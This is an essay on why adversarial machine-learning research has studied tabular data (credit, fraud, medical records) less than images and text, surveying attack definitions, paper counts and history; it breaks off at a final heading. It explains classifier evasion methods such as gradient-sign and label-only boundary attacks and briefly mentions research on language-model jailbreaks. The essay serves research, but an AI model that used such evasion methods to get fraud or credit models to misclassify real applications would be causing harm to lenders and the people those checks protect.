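# Why adversarial machine learning has studied tabular data less than images and text

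## Tables, adversarial examples and the proposed explanations

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and ways to resist them. It centers on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model give the wrong output. Most published work on adversarial examples concerns images and, increasingly, language. But decisions about credit, fraud and healthcare often rely on tabular data, which consists of records stored as rows, with columns (or features) that differ in type, unit and meaning. Researchers who work on tables have noted this mismatch since at least 2019 and have offered various reasons for it, usually in passing.

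### A row, an image and a sentence

A bank might store a loan application as a row with these entries: income, 42,000 euros a year; age, 37; highest education, secondary school; housing, rented; earlier default, no. Income and age are numeric. Education is ordered, since a doctorate ranks above secondary school, but the gap between them can't be measured in units. Housing is categorical, because rented, owned and mortgaged have no natural order. Earlier default is either yes or no. Columns can also depend on one another. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a systematic review by Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a total-debt column that must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt.

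A digital photograph is far more uniform than a table. Every input is the brightness of one colour at one point, typically a whole number from 0 to 255. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) write that table features are "not interchangeable like pixels". Adding one to any pixel value leaves the photograph looking the same, but adding one to the default column gives the applicant a history of not repaying loans.

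A sentence is made up of words or characters, so, like the housing column, it can change only in discrete steps. For example, no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "terrific". But the words or characters all come from one vocabulary, and anyone who knows the language can judge whether an altered sentence still means the same thing.

Models compute with numbers, so categories need a numerical code, usually a one-hot encoding. This replaces the housing column with three columns, one for each possible value, so that rented becomes (1, 0, 0) and owned becomes (0, 1, 0). Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that moving from one category to another changes exactly two positions. Their software treats a code with two ones, or none, as invalid. The encoding also makes rows much longer. A column with fifty occupations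 becomes fifty columns, forty-nine of which are zero in any given row.

### Attacks and how researchers measure them

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns a label from a fixed set, such as "approve" or "reject". Let y be the correct label for x. Under the standard definition, which Dyrmishi and colleagues trace to research on images, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

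f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for an Lp norm, one of a family of formulas that measure the size of a change to a list of numbers. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, L2 is straight-line distance, and L0 counts how many numbers changed. If three pixel values change by 2, 0 and −1, the L∞ norm of the change is 2, the L2 norm is about 2.24 and the L0 norm is 2. The threshold ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that a typical budget in image research lets each pixel value move by at most 8/255 of its range. The budget is a proxy for imperceptibility. A person who compares the two images should notice no difference, and so should still agree that y is the right label. For the loan row, the same formula has to combine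 euros, years and housing codes into one number.

In a table, the altered row must also be feasible, meaning that it obeys the rules of its domain and that someone could really submit it. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) requires x′ to belong to a set of valid rows, which excludes negative ages, fractional numbers of houses, and anything that breaks a business rule.

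Making adversarial examples and submitting them to a model already in use is called an evasion attack. The easiest way to find them uses the gradient. A neural network consists of operations that software can differentiate, and its developers train it by reducing a loss J, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. An attacker can leave the trained network alone and calculate instead how J responds to each input. The result, the gradient, is a list with one entry per input. A positive entry means that raising this input makes the loss larger, a negative entry that lowering it does. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

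x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes an attack that changes every input by exactly ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error. The paper uses a linear model to explain why this works. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by ε·m·n, so changes too small to see add up when n is large. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. In the paper's demonstration, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed a network's label for a photograph.

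The recipe works poorly on the loan row. Applied with ε = 0.1 to the code for rented housing, it might produce (0.9, 0.1, −0.1), which doesn't represent any type of housing. There are also fewer inputs across which tiny changes can add up; one public credit dataset that researchers use for such tests has 28 columns. And many models for tables have no useful gradient. Gradient-boosted trees, long a standard choice, add up the outputs of many small decision trees, which check conditions such as whether income exceeds 40,000 euros. The output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

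How much a missing gradient protects a model depends on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its gradients. In a black-box attack, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. The black-box attack by Kazoom and colleagues can succeed with only the predicted labels. It alters a row until the label flips, then repeatedly halves the interval between the last row that kept its label and the first that lost it, and finally moves columns back towards their original values as long as the label stays wrong. An attacker can also train a copy of the target model and use the copy's gradients. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues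 (2026) trained a small neural network to copy the output probabilities of XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosted tree model, then used gradients from the copy to create rows that they submitted to the original. They did the same with two tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables that make predictions on a new table from examples given as input.

Reports of such attacks often give two figures. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in a wrong output, and robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 applications right and an attack flips 60 of those 80. The success rate is 75% of the 80, while robust accuracy is 20% of all 100. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the two sum to 100% only if the attacker starts exclusively from inputs the model classified correctly,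 so a reader comparing papers has to check which inputs each one started from.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them, with correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one network's error on adversarial images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs, and it takes a lot of computation because the attack has to run throughout training.

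### The claim and the candidate explanations

Researchers have repeatedly claimed that adversarial machine learning has studied tabular data less than images and text, and less than one would expect given the decisions that depend on tables. Ballet and colleagues made this claim in 2019, and Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso repeated it in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2023). Kazoom and colleagues called robustness on structured data "underexplored" in 2025, and Silva and colleagues still described such work as "comparatively limited" in November 2026. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each group was introducing a new attack, framework or tool for tables and so had a reason to describe the area as little studied. Only a count of papers can settle the question, and the result would depend on which data are classed as tabular.

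The literature contains seven candidate explanations.

1. Researchers have no agreed measure of a small change to a row; *TabAttackBench* (2025) uses four (proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity) where image research often makes do with one Lp norm.
2. Rules that tie columns together make many altered rows impossible, and Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, argue that such rules can defeat attacks that rely on gradients.
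3. The models that perform best on tables have often been tree ensembles, which give an attacker no useful gradient.
4. Companies and hospitals keep their tables private, and researchers lacked a common benchmark, a gap that Simonetto and colleagues suspect caused part of the lag.
5. Research attention followed deep learning: of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, collected from four leading security conferences, 89% tested only neural networks.
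6. Demand is weak, because real attackers use simpler means and security practitioners therefore give these defences low priority, as Apruzzese and colleagues also argue.
7. Much of the work exists under other names, such as phishing or intrusion detection, and a search for "tabular" misses it.

These explanations are compatible, and some may reinforce others. For example, the lack of a benchmark can discourage researchers, which makes it less likely that anyone will build one. Adversarial research may also simply have inherited its neglect of tables from machine learning generally. In their position paper *Why Tabular Foundation Models Should Be a Research Priority*, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2024) complain that tables receive hardly any attention in the wider field. They offer three hypotheses: large collections of tables are lacking, strong existing methods are hard to beat (which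 makes a new one hard to publish), and people can easily judge text and images by eye.

The weak-demand explanation seems to apply to images as well. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector that analysed images of webpages, which attackers evaded by cropping, masking or blurring, without using optimisation. If real attackers ignore gradients there too, their habits cannot by themselves explain why researchers wrote so much about images and so little about tables. The explanation needs another premise, for instance that research on tables depends more on industry's interest than research on images does.

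Unlike the other explanations, the claim that research on tabular data appears under other names would mean the gap is smaller than it looks. There is some reason to take this claim seriously. NIST's taxonomy has only one sentence on tabular data and lists malware and network intrusion under cybersecurity. Yet both datasets that Nassiri and colleagues use to study attacks on tabular models are records of network traffic, with 75 and 114 numeric columns. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who found 53 studies that met their criteria, also call the literature fragmented because authors tend to write about one application at a time.

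Nearly every paper opens with the fact that finance and medicine rely on tables, but this is absent from the list of explanations. On its face, the industrial importance of tables should attract researchers. It also makes the neglect matter, since a wrongly approved loan or a missed fraud has a cost that a mislabelled photograph in a test set does not. It may still contribute to the neglect indirectly, through secrecy, because the more money depends on a fraud model, the less its owner gains by publishing the data or the columns. Simonetto and colleagues stress that credit models often use engineered features, which the system computes from the raw fields a person submits, and that applicants cannot see these features. Outside researchers are in much the same position. When the same group looked for public, real-world tables with known rules between columns and a yes/no outcome to predict,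 they found five.

### Why language is the hard comparison

A good explanation must also account for why text, which is discrete too, has been studied so heavily. In the late 2010s, the obstacles to attacking text and tables seemed similar. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) lists three for text: image attacks do not carry over directly because pixel values are continuous and words are not, a gradient step on encoded text yields invalid characters or word sequences, and readers notice even small edits. The first two apply to rows of a table in much the same way.

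Language researchers worked around these obstacles quickly. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a news classifier that read articles character by character, with each character one-hot encoded. Replacing character a with character b moves the one from position a to position b, so the gradient entry for b minus the entry for a estimates how much the swap would raise the loss. One gradient computation is therefore enough to rank every possible swap, and a search combines the best ones. By changing up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier mislabel more than nine in ten articles with at least 90% confidence. If the target were a neural network trained on tables, the same subtraction would rank a switch from rented to owned housing just as well, so discreteness alone cannot explain why research on tables lagged.

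The lack of an agreed measure is also a weak explanation in its simple form, because an ill-defined problem can evidently slow progress without slowing publication. Rando and colleagues observe that adversarial research has moved from image classifiers, where goals and budgets were clear, to large language models, where they are not. Much of this newer work concerns jailbreaks, texts that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, researchers almost always leave the size of the input unbounded, and people have found stronger attacks by hand than algorithms have. Rando and colleagues consider this bad for the field and doubt that another decade of such work will bring meaningful progress, but the research went ahead anyway.

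The remaining explanations concern differences between tables and language, including tree models, private data and commercial interest in chatbots. Perhaps the least obvious difference is that non-experts can judge text more easily. Ebrahimi and colleagues checked that their edits preserved meaning by giving crowd workers 600 news items, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. Almost any literate person could have done this task. The same check on loan applications would need people who know what a plausible application looks like, a difficulty that Ballet and colleagues raised in 2019. Text has since lost some of this advantage. Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts struggle to tell whether a model's instructions for building a bomb would work.

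## Counts of published papers: how large the gap is

Two groups have counted adversarial papers by the kind of data attacked, and a third has searched only for attacks on tables. Images are far ahead in every count. The results for tables differ by a factor of ten or more, mainly because each group defined the subject differently.

### Shares by type of data

Apruzzese and colleagues collected all 88 papers on attacks and defences that four security conferences (ACM CCS, USENIX Security, NDSS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) published from 2019 to 2021. About 55 of these papers (63%) used images in their experiments. Only about four (5%) dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, which are classic computer security problems. Even for a security audience, then, adversarial research was still mostly about images. Nearly all the papers tested only neural networks, so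 few included tree models.

The share of papers that use tables can't be calculated from these figures, because Apruzzese and colleagues coded each paper's data as images, audio, text or other. A paper on loan records would fall under "other", along with one on malware files. Also, only 52% of the papers consider evasion. The rest cover different attacks, such as corrupting the training data or stealing the model, and the balance between images and tables may differ for those attacks.

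*The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, published in April 2021 by the Israeli security company Adversa, has a finer breakdown and covers a much larger set of papers, 1,932 posted to the preprint server arXiv from 2010 to 2019. By area, vision accounts for 65% of the papers, "analytics" for 18%, language (including speech recognition) for 13% and autonomous agents for 4%. The analytics category is too broad to serve as a count of papers on tabular data. By type of data attacked, images account for 60.8%, text for 10.0% and "record" data for 5.5%. Smaller categories include binary files (4.3%), audio (4.1%) and network traffic (2.1%).

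Adversa does not define "record", but the term most naturally means a row of a table. On that reading, papers on images outnumbered papers on tables by eleven to one at the end of the 2010s, while papers on text outnumbered them by less than two to one. Whether text was ahead at all depends on what counts as a table. Malware files and network traffic often reach a classifier as rows of numbers; one malware dataset that researchers use for attacks on tabular models has 2,381 numeric columns. If binary files and traffic count as tables, the share of papers on tables rises to 11.9%, slightly more than the share on text, and images still lead by five to one. Much of the lead that text now has over tables may therefore date from the 2020s.

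Adversa, the source of these figures, advises companies on protecting AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in its claim that the industry is "terrifyingly unprepared" for attacks. It has a less obvious motive to distort the split between images and records. Its share for images is also close to the 63% that Apruzzese and colleagues found in a different set of papers, mostly from later years.

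### Fifty-three papers on tables

Dyrmishi and colleagues looked only for attacks on tabular data. Between 24 February and 4 March 2025, they searched IEEE Xplore, Scopus, the ACM Digital Library and Semantic Scholar for "tabular data" together with either "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example", excluding titles that contained "survey" or "review". After removing duplicates, they had 853 records. They kept 40 after screening titles and abstracts. Four of these were behind paywalls, and they kept 22 of the other 36 after reading them in full.

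They then gathered 102 more candidates by hand, 65 from papers that cited the 22 or were cited by them and 37 from the first hundred results on Google Scholar. They kept 31 of these, which brought the total to 53. The database search for "tabular data" had therefore missed more than half of the papers that the group eventually judged relevant.

The review includes only papers that introduced a new attack aimed at tabular models, the earliest of which first appeared in 2018. The number of papers per year rose until 2021 and then levelled off. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that interest in foundation models and generative AI drew researchers away. *The Forgotten Domain*, Dyrmishi's summary of the review for general readers, describes interest in tabular attacks as stagnant since about 2021. The peak is slight, with twelve papers in 2021 and eleven in 2023, according to the dates in the review's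 appendix.

The 53 papers are spread over 46 venues. Cybersecurity venues published 14, AI or machine-learning venues another 14, and data-mining venues eight. Apruzzese and colleagues examined three years of papers from four conferences and found about 55 with experiments on images. Only one of the 53 appeared at those conferences in those years. The two groups of researchers used different criteria, but that hardly explains a difference this large.

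None of the 53 papers appeared in an AI or machine learning journal, but this makes the gap look larger than it is, because machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Five of the papers appeared at four leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI and IJCAI).

Of the review's 53 papers, 24 present their attack as suitable for tables in general, 19 concern cybersecurity, five concern finance and five concern other applications, such as industrial control and predicting clicks on advertisements. None is framed as a healthcare paper, although introductions to this literature often mention medicine as well as finance. This classification is based on titles and abstracts, and it understates how often researchers tested attacks on financial and medical data. According to the review's list of datasets, 17 of the studies used at least one financial table and seven used a medical one.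 The medical tables range from nine columns on breast cancer to 4,130 columns of electronic health records.

Cybersecurity also leads in citations. On Google Scholar in March 2025, the most cited paper, a 2018 study of an attack on network intrusion detection, had 426 citations. The most cited general paper, by Ballet and colleagues, had 115, and the most cited finance paper, on fraud detection, had 95. The most cited papers in every group first appeared between 2018 and 2021, partly because older papers have had more time to be cited.

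Some papers propose more than one attack, and the review covers 61 in total. Of these, 58 target classification, and very few target tasks with numeric outputs, such as pricing and forecasting. Black-box attacks outnumber white-box ones by 32 to 23. Of the 19 attacks that rely on gradients, 13 adapt a method designed for images. An Lp norm serves as an attack objective in 34 of the 53 studies. Without an agreed measure of a small change to a row, most researchers borrowed the one used for images.

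Dyrmishi and colleagues also checked each study against eight criteria for a practically relevant attack. The table below gives the number of studies that built each criterion into the attack or its evaluation, excluding those that only mentioned it as future work.

| Criterion | Question | Studies (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Does the attack cause wrong outputs? | 53 |
| Feasibility | Do altered rows obey the rules of the domain? | 44 |
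| Dataset suitability | Do the test data fit the supposed threat? | 30 |
| Defence awareness | Does the attack work on a defended model? | 19 |
| Efficiency | How much time or how many queries does it need? | 18 |
| Transferability | Do rows made for one model fool another? | 15 |
| Plausibility | Would an expert find the altered row realistic? | 11 |
| Semantic preservation | Does the correct label stay the same? | 6 |

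The count of 44 for feasibility uses a loose standard, because it includes studies that did no more than keep values within their permitted range. Only 28 enforced relationships between columns, and 13 combined such relationships with valid values and a ban on altering fixed columns such as date of birth. Studies nearly always measured efficacy by error rates, but one study of credit scoring measured how much money the bank would lose.

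The 53 papers also contribute less than their number suggests because researchers seldom share data or code. They use 61 datasets, more than half of which appear in only one study each (the review gives 32 in one place and 34 in another). Twelve studies use one dataset and 22 use two. The most common dataset, used in eight studies, is a revised version of a 1999 collection of network traffic. Two studies use a four-column table of iris flower measurements from 1936, which no one would have a reason to attack. Image researchers, by contrast, can compare results on shared datasets such as ImageNet.

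The review is inconsistent about how many attacks have public code. Its results section reports public code for 21 of the 61 attacks, but its discussion reports that 21 lack it. The first count is right, because the tables describing the attacks mark exactly 21 as having public code. *The Forgotten Domain* also reports a share of about a third. Of the 88 papers from security conferences, 51% came with code, though this figure counts papers rather than attacks.

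### What the search for tables leaves out

The 2018 paper with 426 citations uses tabular inputs, but its authors presented it as a study of intrusion detection and made no general claim about tables. The review included it but probably missed others like it, and a comparison with Adversa's figures gives some idea of how many. Dyrmishi and colleagues list six papers that appeared before 2020. Adversa does not give the number behind its 5.5% for records, but 5.5% of the roughly 1,000 attacks it catalogued would be 55, and 5.5% of its 1,932 papers would be 106. Some of the difference arises because Adversa also counted defences, attacks on training data and studies that reuse known methods. A tenfold difference still suggests that much of the early work on tabular data was not labelled as such.

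Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking published defences, kept the best-known list of papers on adversarial examples. It had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages* from Waseda University in Tokyo. A group at the university has continued the list using a classifier trained on Carlini's entries to recognise words that mark a relevant paper, and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. The papers from August 2026 include one on a benchmark for financial risk models called *FraudBench*, one on a method for evading malware detectors, and one on an intrusion detection system tested against attacks. None of these three papers has the word "tabular" in its title.

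Dyrmishi and colleagues also deliberately excluded attacks that operate before the system turns its input into columns. For example, a phishing detector might compute the length of a web address, the number of links on the page and other features, then classify the resulting row. The review includes attacks that change the row directly but not those that change it by editing the page, although editing the page is closer to what a criminal would do. The count also leaves out work mainly on defences, such as methods for making tree models robust, and tests that use existing attacks, such as benchmarks like the one by Simonetto and colleagues.

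Adding every security paper would overcorrect for this, because some study models whose input isn't tabular. One of the August 2026 papers concerns an intrusion detector that represents traffic as a graph, and some malware classifiers take the raw bytes of a file as input. A fair count would require checking each paper for the model's input format, which is often missing from titles and abstracts.

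The existing counts support only a wide range for tabular data's share of papers. At the low end, the 53 papers make up about 0.8% of all attack papers, if 49% of the papers on Carlini's list are about attacks, as in Adversa's collection. This figure is rough because the list runs six months past the review and some of the 53 may never have appeared on arXiv. The high end is 11.9%, from Adversa's data with malware files and traffic included. The gap with images is large at either end.

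Tabular data's share of adversarial papers has probably fallen since 2021. New attacks on tables stayed at a dozen a year or fewer, while the whole field grew from 1,002 papers in 2019, by Adversa's count, to the 2,806 that the Waseda group collected in just under a year. Work on language models accounts for a good part of that growth. Dozens of the August 2026 titles concern jailbreaks, instructions hidden in a model's input, or false documents planted in the sources a model searches. However, no count from 2025 or 2026 sorts adversarial papers by data type, and the review ends before the recent attacks on tabular foundation models.

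### Comparison with tabular research in general

A small share for tables does not by itself mean that adversarial research neglects them. If tables made up 5% of all machine-learning research and 5% of adversarial research, adversarial researchers would simply be working on the same data as everyone else. The gap exceeds this base rate only if

(adversarial papers on tables ÷ adversarial papers on images) < (all papers on tables ÷ all papers on images).

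By Adversa's figures, the left side is about 1/11, or 1/5 on the broad definition. The right side is harder to measure. The closest attempt is a count by van Breugel and van der Schaar, who searched the abstracts of papers accepted at recent machine-learning conferences for keywords. They found tabular data "heavily underrepresented", but their count is rough and covers only research on foundation models, where one would expect tabular data to be least represented. They also note that a well-known report on foundation models, more than 200 pages long, leaves out tabular ones altogether.

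*Deep Learning within Tabular Data* (2025), a survey of neural networks for tables, covers 127 papers, selected from five databases and published since 2020 in reputable conferences or high-impact journals. Over roughly the same period, the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues lists 47 papers with new attacks on tables. That is more than one attack paper for every three papers on building the models, a higher ratio than one would expect if adversarial researchers had neglected a thriving field. The ratio overstates the relative size of the attack literature, because the review included workshop papers and preprints and the survey did not. The survey also excludes research on tree models, which ought to count as research on tabular models.

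Nobody has yet shown that adversarial research neglects tables more than machine learning as a whole does. Most adversarial research has come from deep learning, and the comparison with deep learning suggests that much of the gap comes from that field. To measure any difference from machine learning as a whole, researchers would need to apply the same rules for what counts as a table to adversarial papers and to a sample of all machine-learning papers from the same years.

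## The historical record: how images became the standard case

Adversarial machine learning began before researchers turned to images and deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first work to 2004 and complain that many later researchers put the start at 2014, when altered photographs that fooled deep networks began to attract wide attention. The early researchers mostly attacked spam filters and asked how much a change would burden the attacker, not whether anyone could see it.

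### Spam filters and the attacker's costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Every column has its own price list, in which Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) is what the adversary pays to change column i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ. The cost of altering a whole row, W(x, x′), is the sum of these prices. The adversary gains a fixed amount, ΔU, whenever a malicious row passes as innocent. It therefore looks for the cheapest row x′ that the classifier lets through, and uses it only if

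W(x, x′) < ΔU.

A spammer, for instance, will not edit an email so heavily that it no longer sells anything. The definition does not use an Lp norm or require the change to go unnoticed. It would also suit a loan application, because it can assign a cost to switching from rented to owned housing as easily as to adding a thousand euros of income, and it can assign a higher cost to raising a value than to lowering it.

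Dalvi and colleagues worked with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up a score for each column's value. The adversary looks for the set of changes that lowers the total score by enough with the least effort, which resembles the knapsack problem. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, but they gave an algorithm that approximates the answer to any desired precision. They also built a filter that accounts for the adversary's best move, and in their spam experiments it sometimes did far better than an ordinary filter.

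This adversary knows everything about the classifier, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered unrealistic. Their attacker can only submit inputs and see the verdicts, as in a modern black-box attack. The attacker starts from an ideal version xᵃ, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and pays

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵃᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the price of moving column i by one unit. If the classifier is linear and the columns are numeric, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost by changing a single column, the one with the highest ratio of weight to price. The number of queries needed to find it grows only polynomially. Yes/no columns are harder. Even deciding whether one of them can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, though when all changes cost the same, an attacker can still find an evasion at no more than twice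 the minimum cost.

Both papers mention fraud, and Lowd and Meek describe a card thief who forgoes certain purchases to avoid detection and so earns less. But both groups ran their experiments only on spam. Spam filters of that period represented an email as a long row of yes/no columns, one for each word, without the mixed types and units that make a loan application awkward to handle. The early theory suited tables well, but there was no early body of experiments on credit or medical records for image research to displace.

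### Two discoveries in 2013

For some years researchers thought that nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 the security researchers Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and succeeded with only 0.025% of the files. The attack was too crude to test the detector properly. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, followed the gradient instead. Their attack looks for the x that minimises g(x), the classifier's score for "malicious", subject to

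d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where x⁰ is the original input, d measures the attacker's effort and d_max caps it. Simple descent can lead to a region where no real data lie and the score means little, so a second term in the objective pulls the attack towards known legitimate examples.

The main target was again PDF malware, with each file represented as a row of about 100 columns that count how often certain keywords occur. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, but adding one is easy, so the group only allowed counts to rise and defined d_max as the number of keywords added. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, almost always failed after five to ten additions. An attacker who trained a copy of the classifier on only 100 files did nearly as well as one who knew the classifier completely. One of the first gradient attacks was therefore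 run on tabular data, with a constraint to keep each row valid.

Before turning to malware in the same paper, Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier labeled it a 7. They called this a "toy example" and included it so that readers could see how the attack worked.

Szegedy and colleagues came to their discovery in the same year with a different purpose. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to interpret what deep networks had learned, and searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer:

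minimise d(x, x′) such that f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Szegedy's group expected the altered images to show changes to the background or the shape of the object, but people could barely see any difference. The group called these images adversarial examples, a name still in use. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk about this history, Carlini describes that line of work as "entirely focused on generalization", meaning how well models handle new inputs, while a parallel line of work considered security.

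The two purposes call for different definitions. Someone investigating why a network fails wants the smallest change that causes a failure, while a criminal wants the most reliable change they can afford. An input that barely crosses the boundary is a poor choice for the criminal because a slight adjustment of the threshold would catch it. According to Biggio and Roli, the main misconception about evasion is that adversarial examples should be minimally altered. That belief prevailed anyway. Kireev and colleagues, who later reintroduced costs for tabular data, write that after the image result researchers "largely abandoned" costs in favor of Lp norms and other distances.

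Biggio has a stake in this account because he helped make one of the two discoveries, but the publication dates support it, as does the amount of rediscovery that he and Roli document. Deep-network researchers reinvented the use of a copied model, which Biggio and colleagues had tested in 2013, and attacks that take repeated gradient steps, which security researchers had already used against other classifiers.

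### What images offered researchers

Image classifiers are unusually convenient to attack. The standard models are neural networks, so researchers can compute gradients without first training a copy. Researchers could also use the same public datasets, such as the MNIST set of handwritten digits, on which both Biggio and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues ran attacks. Images also have few of the validity rules that complicate attacks on tables.

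Attackers also control a model's input more directly when it is an image. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker of an image network knows that the features are the pixels, whereas an attacker of a malware detector may have to guess which properties of a file it measures. An altered digital photograph can be used as it is, but an attacker who finds malware features that fool the detector must still build a working file that produces them, which is difficult for some features.

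Readers can also check an altered image for themselves, whereas checking an altered table takes expert knowledge, as Ballet and colleagues pointed out. The best-known demonstration in the field is Goodfellow and colleagues' photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) still used the panda to explain adversarial examples, although the study was about fraud detection.

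None of these advantages shows that altered photographs were the most pressing threat. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons to give at least one realistic example of a situation where those rules apply. The paper looked for a case in which an attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original and found no compelling one, according to a passage quoted in Modern Descartes' blog post *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018). The post compares using Lp norms to looking for lost keys only under a streetlight.

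Even in the first general paper on tables, Ballet and colleagues kept the Lp norm from the image definition, weighting it by each column's importance. Their method needed continuous numbers, so they treated discrete columns as continuous and dropped unordered categories from the data. For comparison, they ran two attacks from image research because they knew of none for tables. One of these, DeepFool, almost always succeeded on all four credit datasets.

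Someone could have run much the same experiment four years earlier, because DeepFool dates from 2015 and at least two of the four datasets, on German and Australian credit, were already public by then. Fully handling categories and rules between columns would have been harder, but technical difficulty cannot explain why nobody published the simple version until November 2019. Convenience seems a better explanation, since people who wanted to study adversarial examples already had photographs that worked.

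### Libraries and benchmarks

Once researchers had settled on a definition, they built software around it. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) documented CleverHans, one of the first widely used collections of attack code. *Foolbox* (2017), which describes a rival library, introduces the subject as "almost imperceptible perturbations" of a model's input. IBM followed with its own toolbox, described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers under one standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness.

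| Date | Images, or data in general | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Gradient attacks on digits and photographs | Gradient attack on keyword counts from PDF files |
| October 2016 | CleverHans | |
| July 2017 | Foolbox | |
| 2018 | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (July) | Earliest attack in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, on intrusion detection |
| November 2019 | | First general attack on tables, by Ballet and colleagues |
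| October 2020 | RobustBench | |
| 2024 | | Tabular Bench, by Simonetto and colleagues |
| 2025 | | *TabAttackBench* (May) and the first systematic review (June) |

The general libraries did support some tabular models. By version 1.0.0, IBM's toolbox had interfaces to XGBoost and two other popular packages for gradient-boosted trees. But Cartella and colleagues, who used the toolbox on fraud data, report that most of its algorithms were designed for images. Their first results were poor because the attacks stopped as soon as the model's fraud score fell below 0.5, while fraud is so rare that banks set the threshold far lower. If a bank blocks everything that scores above 0.05, an attack that stops at 0.45 is counted as a success even though the bank still blocks the payment. The team fixed this by passing the real threshold to three of the attacks and rewriting the objective of one. The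 image-oriented software slowed them down, but one team was able to adapt it within a single paper.

The lack of a standard benchmark for tabular data looks at least partly like an effect of the field's small size. Simonetto and colleagues consider it a partial cause of the lag in research on tables, but the order of events in image research makes this doubtful. RobustBench arrived almost seven years after the first adversarial photographs, when image research was already producing about a thousand papers a year. It relied on that earlier work for its defended models, which other groups had trained and agreed to share. Research on tables had produced few such models, so Simonetto and colleagues adapted seven defences from computer vision and produced more than 200 model evaluations themselves.

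New attacks on tables became more frequent until 2021 and then levelled off. The lack of a broad benchmark is also a poor explanation for this timing, because there was none before or after that year.

A weaker version of the hypothesis is more plausible. Image researchers had no leaderboard in 2014, but they had shared datasets, while those studying tables used dozens of different ones. This could have kept research on tables small, since each group had little to build on and so added little that others could use. If a common benchmark can break that cycle, papers on tables should have become more frequent after 2024, but the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues ends too early to show whether they did.

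People can also stop maintaining software when interest moves on. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 projects released between 2016 and 2025, most of them academic. As of 21 January 2026, only five had received a code change in the previous 180 days. CleverHans was inactive despite having more than 6,400 stars (bookmarks by users) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The median project lasted about 3.4 years before it went 180 days without a change. An inactive library may still run, but a benchmark for a small field depends on a few people to keep maintaining it.

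### The move to language

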